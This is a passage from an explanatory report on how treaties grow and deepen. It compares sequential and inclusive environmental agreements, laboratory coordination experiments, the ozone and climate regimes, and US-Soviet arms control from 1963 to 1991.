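| Number of treaties | 13 | 7 |
| Mean depth score | 1.62 | 3.43 |
| Average membership at the time of the study | 82 | 94 |

The sequential treaties began with 23 members on average. They were therefore deeper than the inclusive ones, and they also grew to have more members.

The sample includes only seven sequential treaties, and the depth scores depend on the scorer's judgement. But those seven would have to lose about 13 points in total to match the inclusive average, so a few doubtful scores would not remove the difference. Selection is a more serious problem, because founders who already want strict rules may choose to start small. Their preference for strict rules would then explain both the small start and the depth. A comparison of surviving treaties can also miss small clubs that nobody else joined.

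Downs and colleagues warn that their method is least suited to security. A group of states can start cleaning up a sea without its worst polluter and still get a cleaner sea, but states that disarm without their most dangerous rival may be worse off than before. The same worry applies to AI, where governments have tried both summits with broad membership and talks between the US and China.

### Growing a group in the laboratory

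In the voting model, reluctance is the reason to start small. Another reason is fear that others won't do their part, which grows with the size of the group. If each member is 95 per cent likely to do their part, the chance that everyone will is 81 per cent in a group of four but only 20 per cent in a group of 31.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested whether a large group could coordinate well if it grew slowly from a small one. Participants played a stag hunt in which each chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on a player's own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents.

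Group size strongly affected the results of earlier experiments with this game. About 86 per cent of pairs reached the highest level by the fifth round, while every group of eight or more had fallen to the lowest. In each of Weber's five control groups, 12 students played together from the start, and all five groups also ended at the lowest level.

In 12 other sessions, two students began alone and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round. Five of the nine groups kept the minimum at 3 or higher for at least two rounds after reaching full size, and three of those five achieved the maximum of 7. In the other three sessions, the newcomers had waited in another room and did not know the earlier results. All three groups had dropped to the lowest level by the time they had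 eight members.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If each session counts as one observation, the informed groups' advantage over the control groups is not significant by the usual standard (p is just under 0.1). Even among the informed groups, four out of nine failed. In one, members came to expect the minimum to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and lowered their own choices to match.

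People may also be poor judges of the right pace. In a related experiment that Weber describes, a player acting as manager decided when to add members, and all four managers added them too quickly at first. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7. Groups can also do well without a manager. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the game in which larger groups could earn more, players could leave groups, and groups could merge. Small groups of committed players formed, doubters adopted their way of playing, and large, efficient groups prevailed in most of the communities.

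As in the Beijing experiment, confidence did not last among partners who had not shared the experience. Members of a growing treaty may therefore need to let prospective members see it working, for instance by publishing inspection results or admitting observers. But Weber's players all wanted the same outcome, whereas a state may prefer to pollute.

### Do more members mean weaker terms?

The voting model assumes that every member has to accept the same terms. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that without this assumption the argument for leaving out reluctant states can fail. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and every member must be willing to sign the treaty and comply with it.

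One example has five polluting states. Left alone, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth, the reluctant one, would emit 2. One of the other four makes the proposal.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

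Three of the other states make deeper cuts when the reluctant state is included. Its reduction from 2 to 1.34 benefits them greatly, so they will do more in return. They could not make this bargain if the keen states had to match the reluctant state's limit.

However, the model conveniently assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so the reluctant state gains nothing but delay by holding out. Real treaties usually let a state stay out while the others go ahead, and the reluctant state would be better off outside a four-state treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any itself.

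Studies of larger samples give little support to a simple trade-off between how many members an agreement has and how much it demands of them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with specific obligations had fewer members, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. Treaties that offered financial or technical help had more members. Slapin and Gray found no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations* (2014).

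Counting ratifications has its own weakness, because a country can ratify a strict treaty that requires nothing of that country. Bernauer and colleagues also recognise that governments may keep the hardest problems off the agenda, or weaken a text during negotiations to attract members. Either would make strict terms seem to deter fewer countries than they do.

A trade-off may still appear later, as an organisation grows. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the World Trade Organization and the treaty it grew out of, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Both increased trade between members most when membership was smallest, and as more countries joined, the effect eventually became too small to detect. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to consensus decision-making, which gives every new member a veto. Members could not agree to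 ban newer kinds of trade barrier, so governments used those in place of the tariffs they had given up.

Consensus would be worse than a two-thirds rule for the inclusive treaty with 31 members. After ten years state 31 wants only an 11 per cent cut, so it would veto any increase and the treaty's cut would still be 16 per cent. Consensus would help a sequential treaty keep its original strength, because the founders could veto any weakening, but each new member would make the treaty harder to strengthen.

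These studies suggest that a large membership need not weaken a treaty if members can take on different obligations and no single member can block changes. Founders who expect to need stricter terms later therefore have good reason to settle the voting rules before admitting more members. The ozone and climate treaties handled voting rules very differently.

### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research and exchange information on the ozone layer. It did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the layer, because negotiators could not agree on controls. They agreed to keep talking, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

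The Vienna Convention gave negotiators a legal framework and a reason to meet again, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That news might have led to a protocol even without the convention, although scientists were still working out the cause of the hole when governments signed the protocol.

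Montreal's effect on what followed is easier to trace, because several of its provisions helped the parties take further steps. They could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratifications. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption of those chemicals could decide, and the decision bound all of them. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen two years later, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Adding new chemicals still required an amendment that each government had to ratify. The most recent major amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

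The protocol also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them. A country therefore had to join to keep trading these chemicals with the main industrial economies. In the voting model, latecomers accept stricter terms than they would have chosen only if membership brings this kind of benefit.

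Poorer countries objected instead to the cost. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and the London meeting added a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to help them replace the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The ozone treaties do not fit neatly into either of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's categories. When the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, its only members were 29 states and the European Community, but according to Gilligan they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption. The protocol gained more member states over time, but it included almost all the major consumers from the beginning. Where a few parties cause most of the danger, the members' share of the problem is a more useful measure than their number. The treaty's rules reflected this by requiring ratification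 by at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption before the protocol could take effect.

The prospect of an agreement also did some harm. If governments expect to measure future cuts from current output, they have a reason to raise output first. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence of this before 1987, with a net increase in world production. An early agreement that announces a stricter one could create the same incentive, unless it sets a baseline from before the talks began.

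### The climate treaties

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992, followed the ozone pattern of a general treaty first and a protocol with targets later. Almost every country joined. Its parties agreed to report their emissions and meet every year, and industrial countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels. However, the parties never agreed on voting rules for major decisions, so those decisions require consensus.

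The convention also distinguished between industrial and developing countries, and in 1995 its parties agreed that the next treaty would place no new obligations on developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrial countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Because developing countries were exempt, the US, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Its Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period.

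The Kyoto Protocol resembled a sequential agreement within an inclusive one, since a smaller group took on strict obligations first and others were supposed to follow. Instead, the group shrank as Canada withdrew and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets after the first ones ended in 2012. The amendment setting the second round of targets came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day those targets expired.

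Free-riding is the usual explanation for why small coalitions stop growing. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) observe in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that there is no feasible way to confine the benefits of lower carbon emissions to the countries that cut them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a coalition as stable when no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and its members do better together than without cooperation. A coalition can therefore become stable while it is still small.

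Nobody can confine the benefits of a stable climate to members, but the same is true of an intact ozone layer, so this cannot fully explain why the Montreal Protocol grew and Kyoto did not. Montreal also offered members trade benefits and, later, money. Kyoto had some funding, including a scheme that paid for projects in developing countries, but those countries could take part without accepting a target. It had no trade measures against countries that stayed out. In these two cases, starting with willing members led to growth only when outsiders had something to lose.

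The Paris Agreement of 2015 went back to including everyone, but this time each country sets its own target. Countries submit a new target every five years, which is meant to go beyond the last, and they also review their collective progress every five years. No country has to accept a limit proposed by another, which made it possible to include the US, China and India. But governments are not legally bound to meet their targets and face no penalty for choosing weak ones. The US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice of leaving again in January 2025.

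Some theory supports accepting looser terms in return for wider membership. In the model from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, countries that cooperate only partially can form a coalition that starts small and grows large, and broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. The Paris Agreement has broad membership, and its five-year targets give governments regular chances to strengthen their commitments, but the procedure cannot force them to do so.

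The early climate treaties helped the later ones. The 1992 convention created the annual meetings and national emissions reports that Paris relies on, and Kyoto provided methods for measuring and trading emissions. Without them, a global agreement in 2015 would have been harder to reach. But the first two treaties' division of countries exempted some of the fastest-growing emitters from binding targets and took more than two decades to loosen. The early treaties probably made a further agreement more likely, but the record gives much less reason to think they made it stronger.

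### Was ozone just the cheaper problem?

These differences in design may matter less than they seem to. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, for a limited range of products such as refrigerators, foams, solvents and sprays. Fossil fuels, by contrast, power transport, industry, heating and much of the electricity supply. If ozone depletion was simply cheap to stop, governments would have stopped it under almost any treaty, and a climate agreement with Montreal's rules might have attracted few members.

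The strongest evidence against this explanation concerns the cost itself. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific research and innovation on alternatives to the banned chemicals. An earlier version of the paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection with the ozone layer. After governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. Dugoua therefore disputes the common account that good substitutes were already available and the treaty merely ratified the fact.

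On this view, the low cost resulted partly from the first agreement. A 50 per cent cut was modest compared with the phase-out that followed, but it was binding, so chemical companies could expect a market for replacements. Better replacements then made the phase-out cheaper. This positive feedback worked by lowering costs and did not require governments to trust each other more.

The comparison does not fully isolate the treaty's effect. Even without a protocol, news about the ozone hole would have encouraged research on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison molecules, so some of the increase may be a response to the science or to the expectation that individual countries would act alone. The protocol could also speed up the search for substitutes only because that search had a good chance of success. Companies had to replace a family of chemicals, which is easier than replacing the main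 energy source of the world economy.

Energy costs have also fallen, but the climate treaties contributed less to the decline. The cost of solar power dropped by more than 80 per cent during the 2010s, largely because of subsidies in countries such as Germany and mass production in China. Kyoto's targets gave some governments a reason to support clean energy, though governments also had domestic reasons for many of the subsidies. Cheaper solar panels have since made stronger climate pledges easier to make, much as cheaper substitutes helped the ozone negotiators.

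Cost probably explains why governments could initially agree on CFC limits, and why no plausible set of rules would have made the climate as easy to protect. It explains less well why, within three years of signing, they had agreed to replace a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. They needed new science and better substitutes to do that, but they also needed a procedure that let them act on both quickly, and the fund that brought in China and India.

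Trade measures are harder to apply to carbon, because almost every traded product takes energy to make. Even so, the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods in January 2026. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol's approach than anything in the climate treaties. However, the charge depends on those emissions and any carbon price already paid on them, not on whether the exporting country has joined an agreement.

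## How did nuclear agreements build on each other between 1963 and 1991?

Most Cold War nuclear agreements were between two governments, whose main problem was whether they could rely on each other. In 1963 the US and the Soviet Union signed a test ban with no inspections, and in 1991 they signed a treaty that let each side's inspectors count the warheads on the other's missiles. In PBS's *Cold War Turning Point* (2013), the arms control analyst Daryl Kimball credits President Kennedy's speech of June 1963 and the treaty that followed it with creating momentum for later treaties. Some of those treaties did build on what earlier ones had established, but others owed more to a crisis or a change of leader.

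| Date | Agreement | Main terms | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline | Direct link between Washington and Moscow | None |
| 5 August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Each side's own instruments |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | States without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and nuclear states do not help them to | International inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
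| 26 May 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site (one site each under a 1974 protocol) | Satellites and other remote means; a standing commission |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Same as the ABM Treaty |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops | Voluntary invitations to observers |
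| September 1986 | Stockholm Document | 42 days' notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory invitations to observers at larger activities; inspections on demand |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections for 13 years |
| 31 July 1991 | START I | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Twelve kinds of inspection; permanent monitoring at missile factories |

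### An arms race in reverse

In 1962 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, published a plan for one superpower to start making small concessions without waiting for a treaty. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Osgood had noticed that each side copied the other's hostile moves, and that each such move confirmed the other's picture of an enemy. But they sometimes copied friendly moves too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a news report of a talk, gives his example from early that year, when the Soviet Union released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy then repeated that flights by U-2 spy planes had stopped.

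Under Osgood's rules, as listed in a *Clinton St. Quarterly* article (1987), a government announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It draws its steps from different fields, such as science, trade and arms, so that the opponent can't predict the next one. It takes greater risks only as the other side reciprocates, but it keeps making concessions for a considerable time even without a response. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough to keep the country safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

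Those two requirements conflict, as they do in Kydd's model, and Osgood's plan relies on repetition to reconcile them. If an untrustworthy rival would take any conciliatory step half the time, one step raises trust from one third to one half, a second raises it to two thirds, and a third to four fifths. This works only if each step is a separate test, and an untrustworthy rival waiting for a bigger gain will take all three. Bidgood, who favours a return to GRIT, cites Nicholas Wheeler's related criticism that nothing in the method ensures a partner will stay trustworthy on later issues, where the stakes and the temptation are greater.

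Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, made a more basic objection in the 1960s. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests that would remain even if fear were relieved, and he thought concessions might create new fears, such as among workers whose jobs depended on making weapons. If he was right, the superpowers were closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and reassurance would not be enough. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misread each other's motives. She recommends either a series of limited agreements that test good faith or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy.

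### The exchange of 1963

The superpowers had already tried matching each other's restraint, with poor results. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. The US and Britain agreed to join a moratorium that autumn, and all three countries hurried through more tests before it began. According to McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, technical doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition for public opinion weakened the moratorium over nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

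The failed attempt left some useful technical work. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton. It could also detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, but telling those from earthquakes might require a visit to the site. The number of visits became the main obstacle to a complete ban. American negotiators first proposed 20 a year and later came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

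In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the US suggested banning only the tests that were easy to detect. Khrushchev rejected this until the late spring of 1963.

In a speech on 10 June 1963 (*American University Commencement*, 1963), Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had signed the hotline agreement. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on 25 July. According to Russia Matters, both sides announced further steps in the following months, including cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear weapons material, and modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe.

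The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", and it seemed to confirm Osgood's theory. In his account, it ended because the Soviet Union began offering initiatives of its own, which Washington had to match or else damage the new mood, at a time when Western hopes were rising faster than the administration wanted. West Germany was also objecting, and an election year was approaching. Etzioni did not think concessions had failed. Bunn adds that Etzioni missed further initiatives under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

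The order of events makes Kennedy's speech look less important. He announced in it that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and he mentioned the hotline as an existing proposal. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, both superpowers had included better communications between leaders in their 1962 disarmament proposals. The US proposed the link again that December, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for it. The speech may have hastened the hotline agreement, but it did not originate the idea.

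The concessions also required little sacrifice, so even an untrustworthy government could have made them. The US had carried out a long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it lost little at first by pausing, and both sides could later reverse their concessions. The two governments also had a reason to cooperate that did not depend on trusting each other. Kennedy's advisers hoped that a test ban would restrain or isolate China, which was about to become a nuclear power. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China too.

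It is uncertain whether Kennedy was trying out Osgood's plan, GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, so the White House had it, but that doesn't show that it guided policy.

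The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told Harriman the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this the day after negotiations ended, when praise was easy, but he had also just accepted a limited ban that he had been refusing a few months earlier. The speech probably made it easier to complete an agreement that the missile crisis and the quarrel with China had already brought within reach.

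The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by allowing underground tests to continue. Western governments had feared that an agreement without strict verification would set a bad precedent, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). The treaty set a precedent of limiting only activities that each side could observe from outside the other's territory.

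The parties to the 1963 treaty also promised to keep negotiating towards a complete test ban. Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, traces that promise through the NPT and a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Later negotiators copied the 1963 withdrawal clause more closely, which left them one fewer difficult question to settle in each new treaty. The clause, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The NPT contains nearly the same clause. Both SALT I agreements, the INF Treaty and START I do too, but they require six months' notice.

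### From the test ban to SALT

The NPT depended on an earlier bargain about Europe. The US had been planning a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several NATO countries would run together, but the Soviet Union opposed anything that might bring West Germany closer to having its own bomb. According to McDonnell, the two governments reached an understanding between 1964 and 1966 that preserved NATO's existing arrangements and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force.

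The test ban contributed less directly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy was interested in a test ban, in large part, because he worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and American and Soviet officials were discussing that problem in 1962, before either treaty existed. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. Because the two treaties had a common cause, it is hard to show that the first led to the second.

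The NPT was also easier for the superpowers to agree on than limits on their own weapons. McDonnell finds that nuclear cooperation between rivals is more likely to last when neither expects to gain an advantage, when leaders think long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. The NPT gave neither superpower an advantage, and it required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers' cooperation on it was therefore weak evidence that they could agree to limit their own missiles.

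The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliged the US and the Soviet Union to negotiate in good faith about ending the arms race. On the day it opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two countries would begin talks on strategic weapons, the long-range systems that could reach each other's territory. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the US postponed the talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

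A 1970 article in The New York Review of Books complained that these talks, which began in 1969, could and should have begun in 1963. The six-year gap is evidence against the view that the test ban created steady momentum. Two changes in the meantime, neither of which resulted from the treaties of the 1960s, had made an agreement on missiles more attractive. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the US in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer lock in a large American lead, and reconnaissance satellites could now count missile silos reliably.

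The SALT I Interim Agreement froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at the number already built or under construction, about 1,054 for the US and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other remote equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide anything from it. Like the 1963 test ban, the agreement limited only what each side could verify remotely. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see, and both sides kept adding them.

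The ABM Treaty added a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise complaints in private. In one early case, the US asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles, and the Soviet side explained that they were launch control centres. In another, Soviet officials objected to shelters over some American silos, which made the silos harder to observe. The commission also agreed on procedures for dismantling old launchers. The INF Treaty and START I later set up similar commissions.

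The SALT talks also improved the hotline. The negotiators set up a special group to work on it, and in September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. The larger negotiation strengthened the smaller measure rather than growing out of it.

SALT II, which the leaders signed in June 1979, never came into force, but in it the two sides agreed for the first time on a list of how many weapons of each type they had. The INF Treaty and START I each came with a far more detailed exchange of data.

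### From notices to inspections

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give notice of large military manoeuvres so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. They could choose whether to invite observers. These confidence-building measures were not legally binding and required little change in behaviour.

In 1986 the same 35 states met in Stockholm and made the Helsinki rules much stricter. They doubled the notice required for military activities, roughly halved the number of troops that triggered it, and required states to invite observers to most activities involving at least 17,000 troops. Any state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection on another's territory, and the host could not refuse. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48, although no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The Soviet Union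 had never before accepted on-site military inspections without a right of refusal. In August 1987 American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

The Stockholm negotiators inherited their forum, their members and the basic idea of notification from the earlier Helsinki agreement, but this framework was not enough to produce a stronger agreement. The talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, decided to accept inspections.

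The INF Treaty took inspection much further. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the US to destroy 846 within three years of the treaty coming into force in June 1988. Inspectors checked the numbers each side had declared, watched the missiles being destroyed, and visited bases again after they closed. They could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Each side could station a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled a permitted one with a similar-looking stage. The Soviet team went to Magna, Utah.

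START I reused most of these methods. When it came into force in December 1994, American monitors were already at the gates of Votkinsk, and they stayed to do the same job for the new treaty. The US agency that had trained inspectors for the INF Treaty also took on the new inspections. Notifications for both treaties went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of communication offices that the two governments had agreed in September 1987 to set up.

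START I also needed new methods, because limits are harder to verify than bans. Finding one missile proves a violation of a complete ban, but to verify a limit, inspectors have to know how many missiles exist and how many warheads each one carries. START I therefore allowed up to ten inspections a year in which inspectors chose a missile and looked at its front section to count the warheads. The two sides also agreed to share data from their missile test flights.

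The INF Treaty's effect on START I is the clearest example of positive feedback in the series. The INF Treaty produced trained inspectors, tested procedures, and evidence that foreign monitors could work at a secret factory without causing a crisis. These made a more intrusive treaty easier to carry out and less frightening. But negotiators had been working on both treaties in parallel since 1985, and the US would have insisted on inspections under START I anyway. The INF Treaty probably contributed more to the quality of the inspections, and to the military's willingness to accept them, than to the decision to have them.

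### Gorbachev's concessions

The change in Soviet policy is the main historical case for Kydd's theory of costly signals. Gorbachev's early gestures persuaded few people in Washington. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half, while the US continued testing. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, an offer that a Soviet leader with no intention of disarming could also have made. According to Savranskaya's *Bringing Down the Walls* (2014), the proposal was serious, but Western governments dismissed it as propaganda.

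Later steps were much harder to imitate. In the INF Treaty, Gorbachev gave up 1,000 more missiles than the Americans, let in American inspectors, and dropped the demand that British and French missiles count towards the limits. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, whatever the West did. In 1989 he let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

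American trust grew slowly. In January 1989, more than a year after the INF Treaty, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still suggested that Gorbachev's peace offensive might be an attempt to make trouble in the Western alliance. This caution fits Kydd's model, because a Soviet government that wanted only a pause in the competition might have given up some missiles but would hardly have given up Eastern Europe.

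Gorbachev also needed reassurance before he would take such risks. Savranskaya attributes much of that reassurance to his letters and meetings with President Reagan. Their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, produced no major agreement, but it convinced Gorbachev that Reagan would not start a nuclear war. Two months later his future adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that nobody would attack the Soviet Union "even if we disarm totally". Personal contact was not enough at Reykjavik in October 1986, where the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons but failed because Reagan would not restrict tests of a planned missile defence system. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines and did not believe him.

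Sceptics argue that the Soviet Union had to make these concessions because it could not afford another arms race. If they are right, the concessions revealed less about Soviet intentions, because an aggressive leader in the same position would have made them too. Chernyaev's diary gives this view some support, since the same entry describes the arms race as a burden the country had to shed to revive.

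But Gorbachev's predecessors had also led a weak economy without making comparable concessions. Savranskaya cites a 1983 CIA finding that Soviet spending on military equipment had been almost flat since 1976, so the slowdown began well before Gorbachev took power. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Reagan's hard line had strengthened opponents of compromise in Moscow.

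*Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) tests the economic explanation by comparing two disputes. In 1990 Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO, but he never returned to Japan the Kurile Islands, which Soviet forces had taken in 1945. Germany mattered more to Soviet security, and Japan was also offering economic help, so a government that was simply trading concessions for money should have been more willing to give up the islands than to accept a united Germany in NATO. Forsberg argues that Gorbachev had come to trust West German leaders but not Japanese ones.

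The comparison is weaker evidence against an explanation based on power. By 1990 East Germany was collapsing, and Gorbachev could have kept it only by force, while keeping the islands required almost nothing of him. Economic weakness explains well why he wanted to spend less on arms, and military realities help explain why he gave way on Germany. Neither explains as easily why he accepted foreign inspectors and lopsided cuts, when he could have saved money by reducing Soviet forces quietly. The West could therefore learn something about him from those choices that it could not learn from the state of the Soviet economy.

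Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, suggests that the political risk to the leader who sends a signal does more to convince a rival than what the country gives up. Gorbachev took such a risk with the troop cuts of 1988, which went against the interests of the Soviet military, whose support he needed. Bowen examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and finds that American officials judged five correctly. Three of the four misjudgements date from 1955 and 1956, while four of the five correct judgements came after the SALT talks had begun. This pattern may also mean that years of negotiation had made American officials better at reading Soviet behaviour, although nine selected cases can't settle the matter.

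### The matched initiatives of 1991

The last exchange in the series looked much like Osgood's plan, GRIT. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the US would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert and invited the Soviet Union to respond. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bidgood counts this as the second use of GRIT, after Kennedy's.

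A crisis again pushed governments to act quickly. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials feared losing track of thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years.

But Bush and Gorbachev also built on START I, which they had signed two months earlier. Bush immediately took off alert the missiles that the treaty would eventually eliminate, and Gorbachev promised to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 the treaty permitted. The treaty's inspections did not cover the new promises about short-range weapons. American inspectors would be able to count the warheads on a Soviet intercontinental missile, but they had no right to check whether the Soviet army had destroyed its nuclear artillery shells.

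## Why do series of arms agreements stop or come undone?

The Soviet Union dissolved three months after the exchange of initiatives in 1991. The treaties it had made with the US to limit missiles and missile defences have since ended. The US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, the successor to START I, expired in February 2026. Agreements on warships and biological weapons also had problems. In some cases the parties had no good way to check compliance, and in others they could check it well enough but at least one of them no longer wanted the agreement.

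### Warships between the world wars

In February 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped the total tonnage of their battleships and stopped nearly all construction of new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a cap three fifths the size of the American and British ones. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman credit this treaty and its successor with holding back naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it went to sea. Smaller violations could go undetected, and Italy and Japan both built cruisers well over the permitted weight. But the British Admiralty was confident it would spot any large excess.

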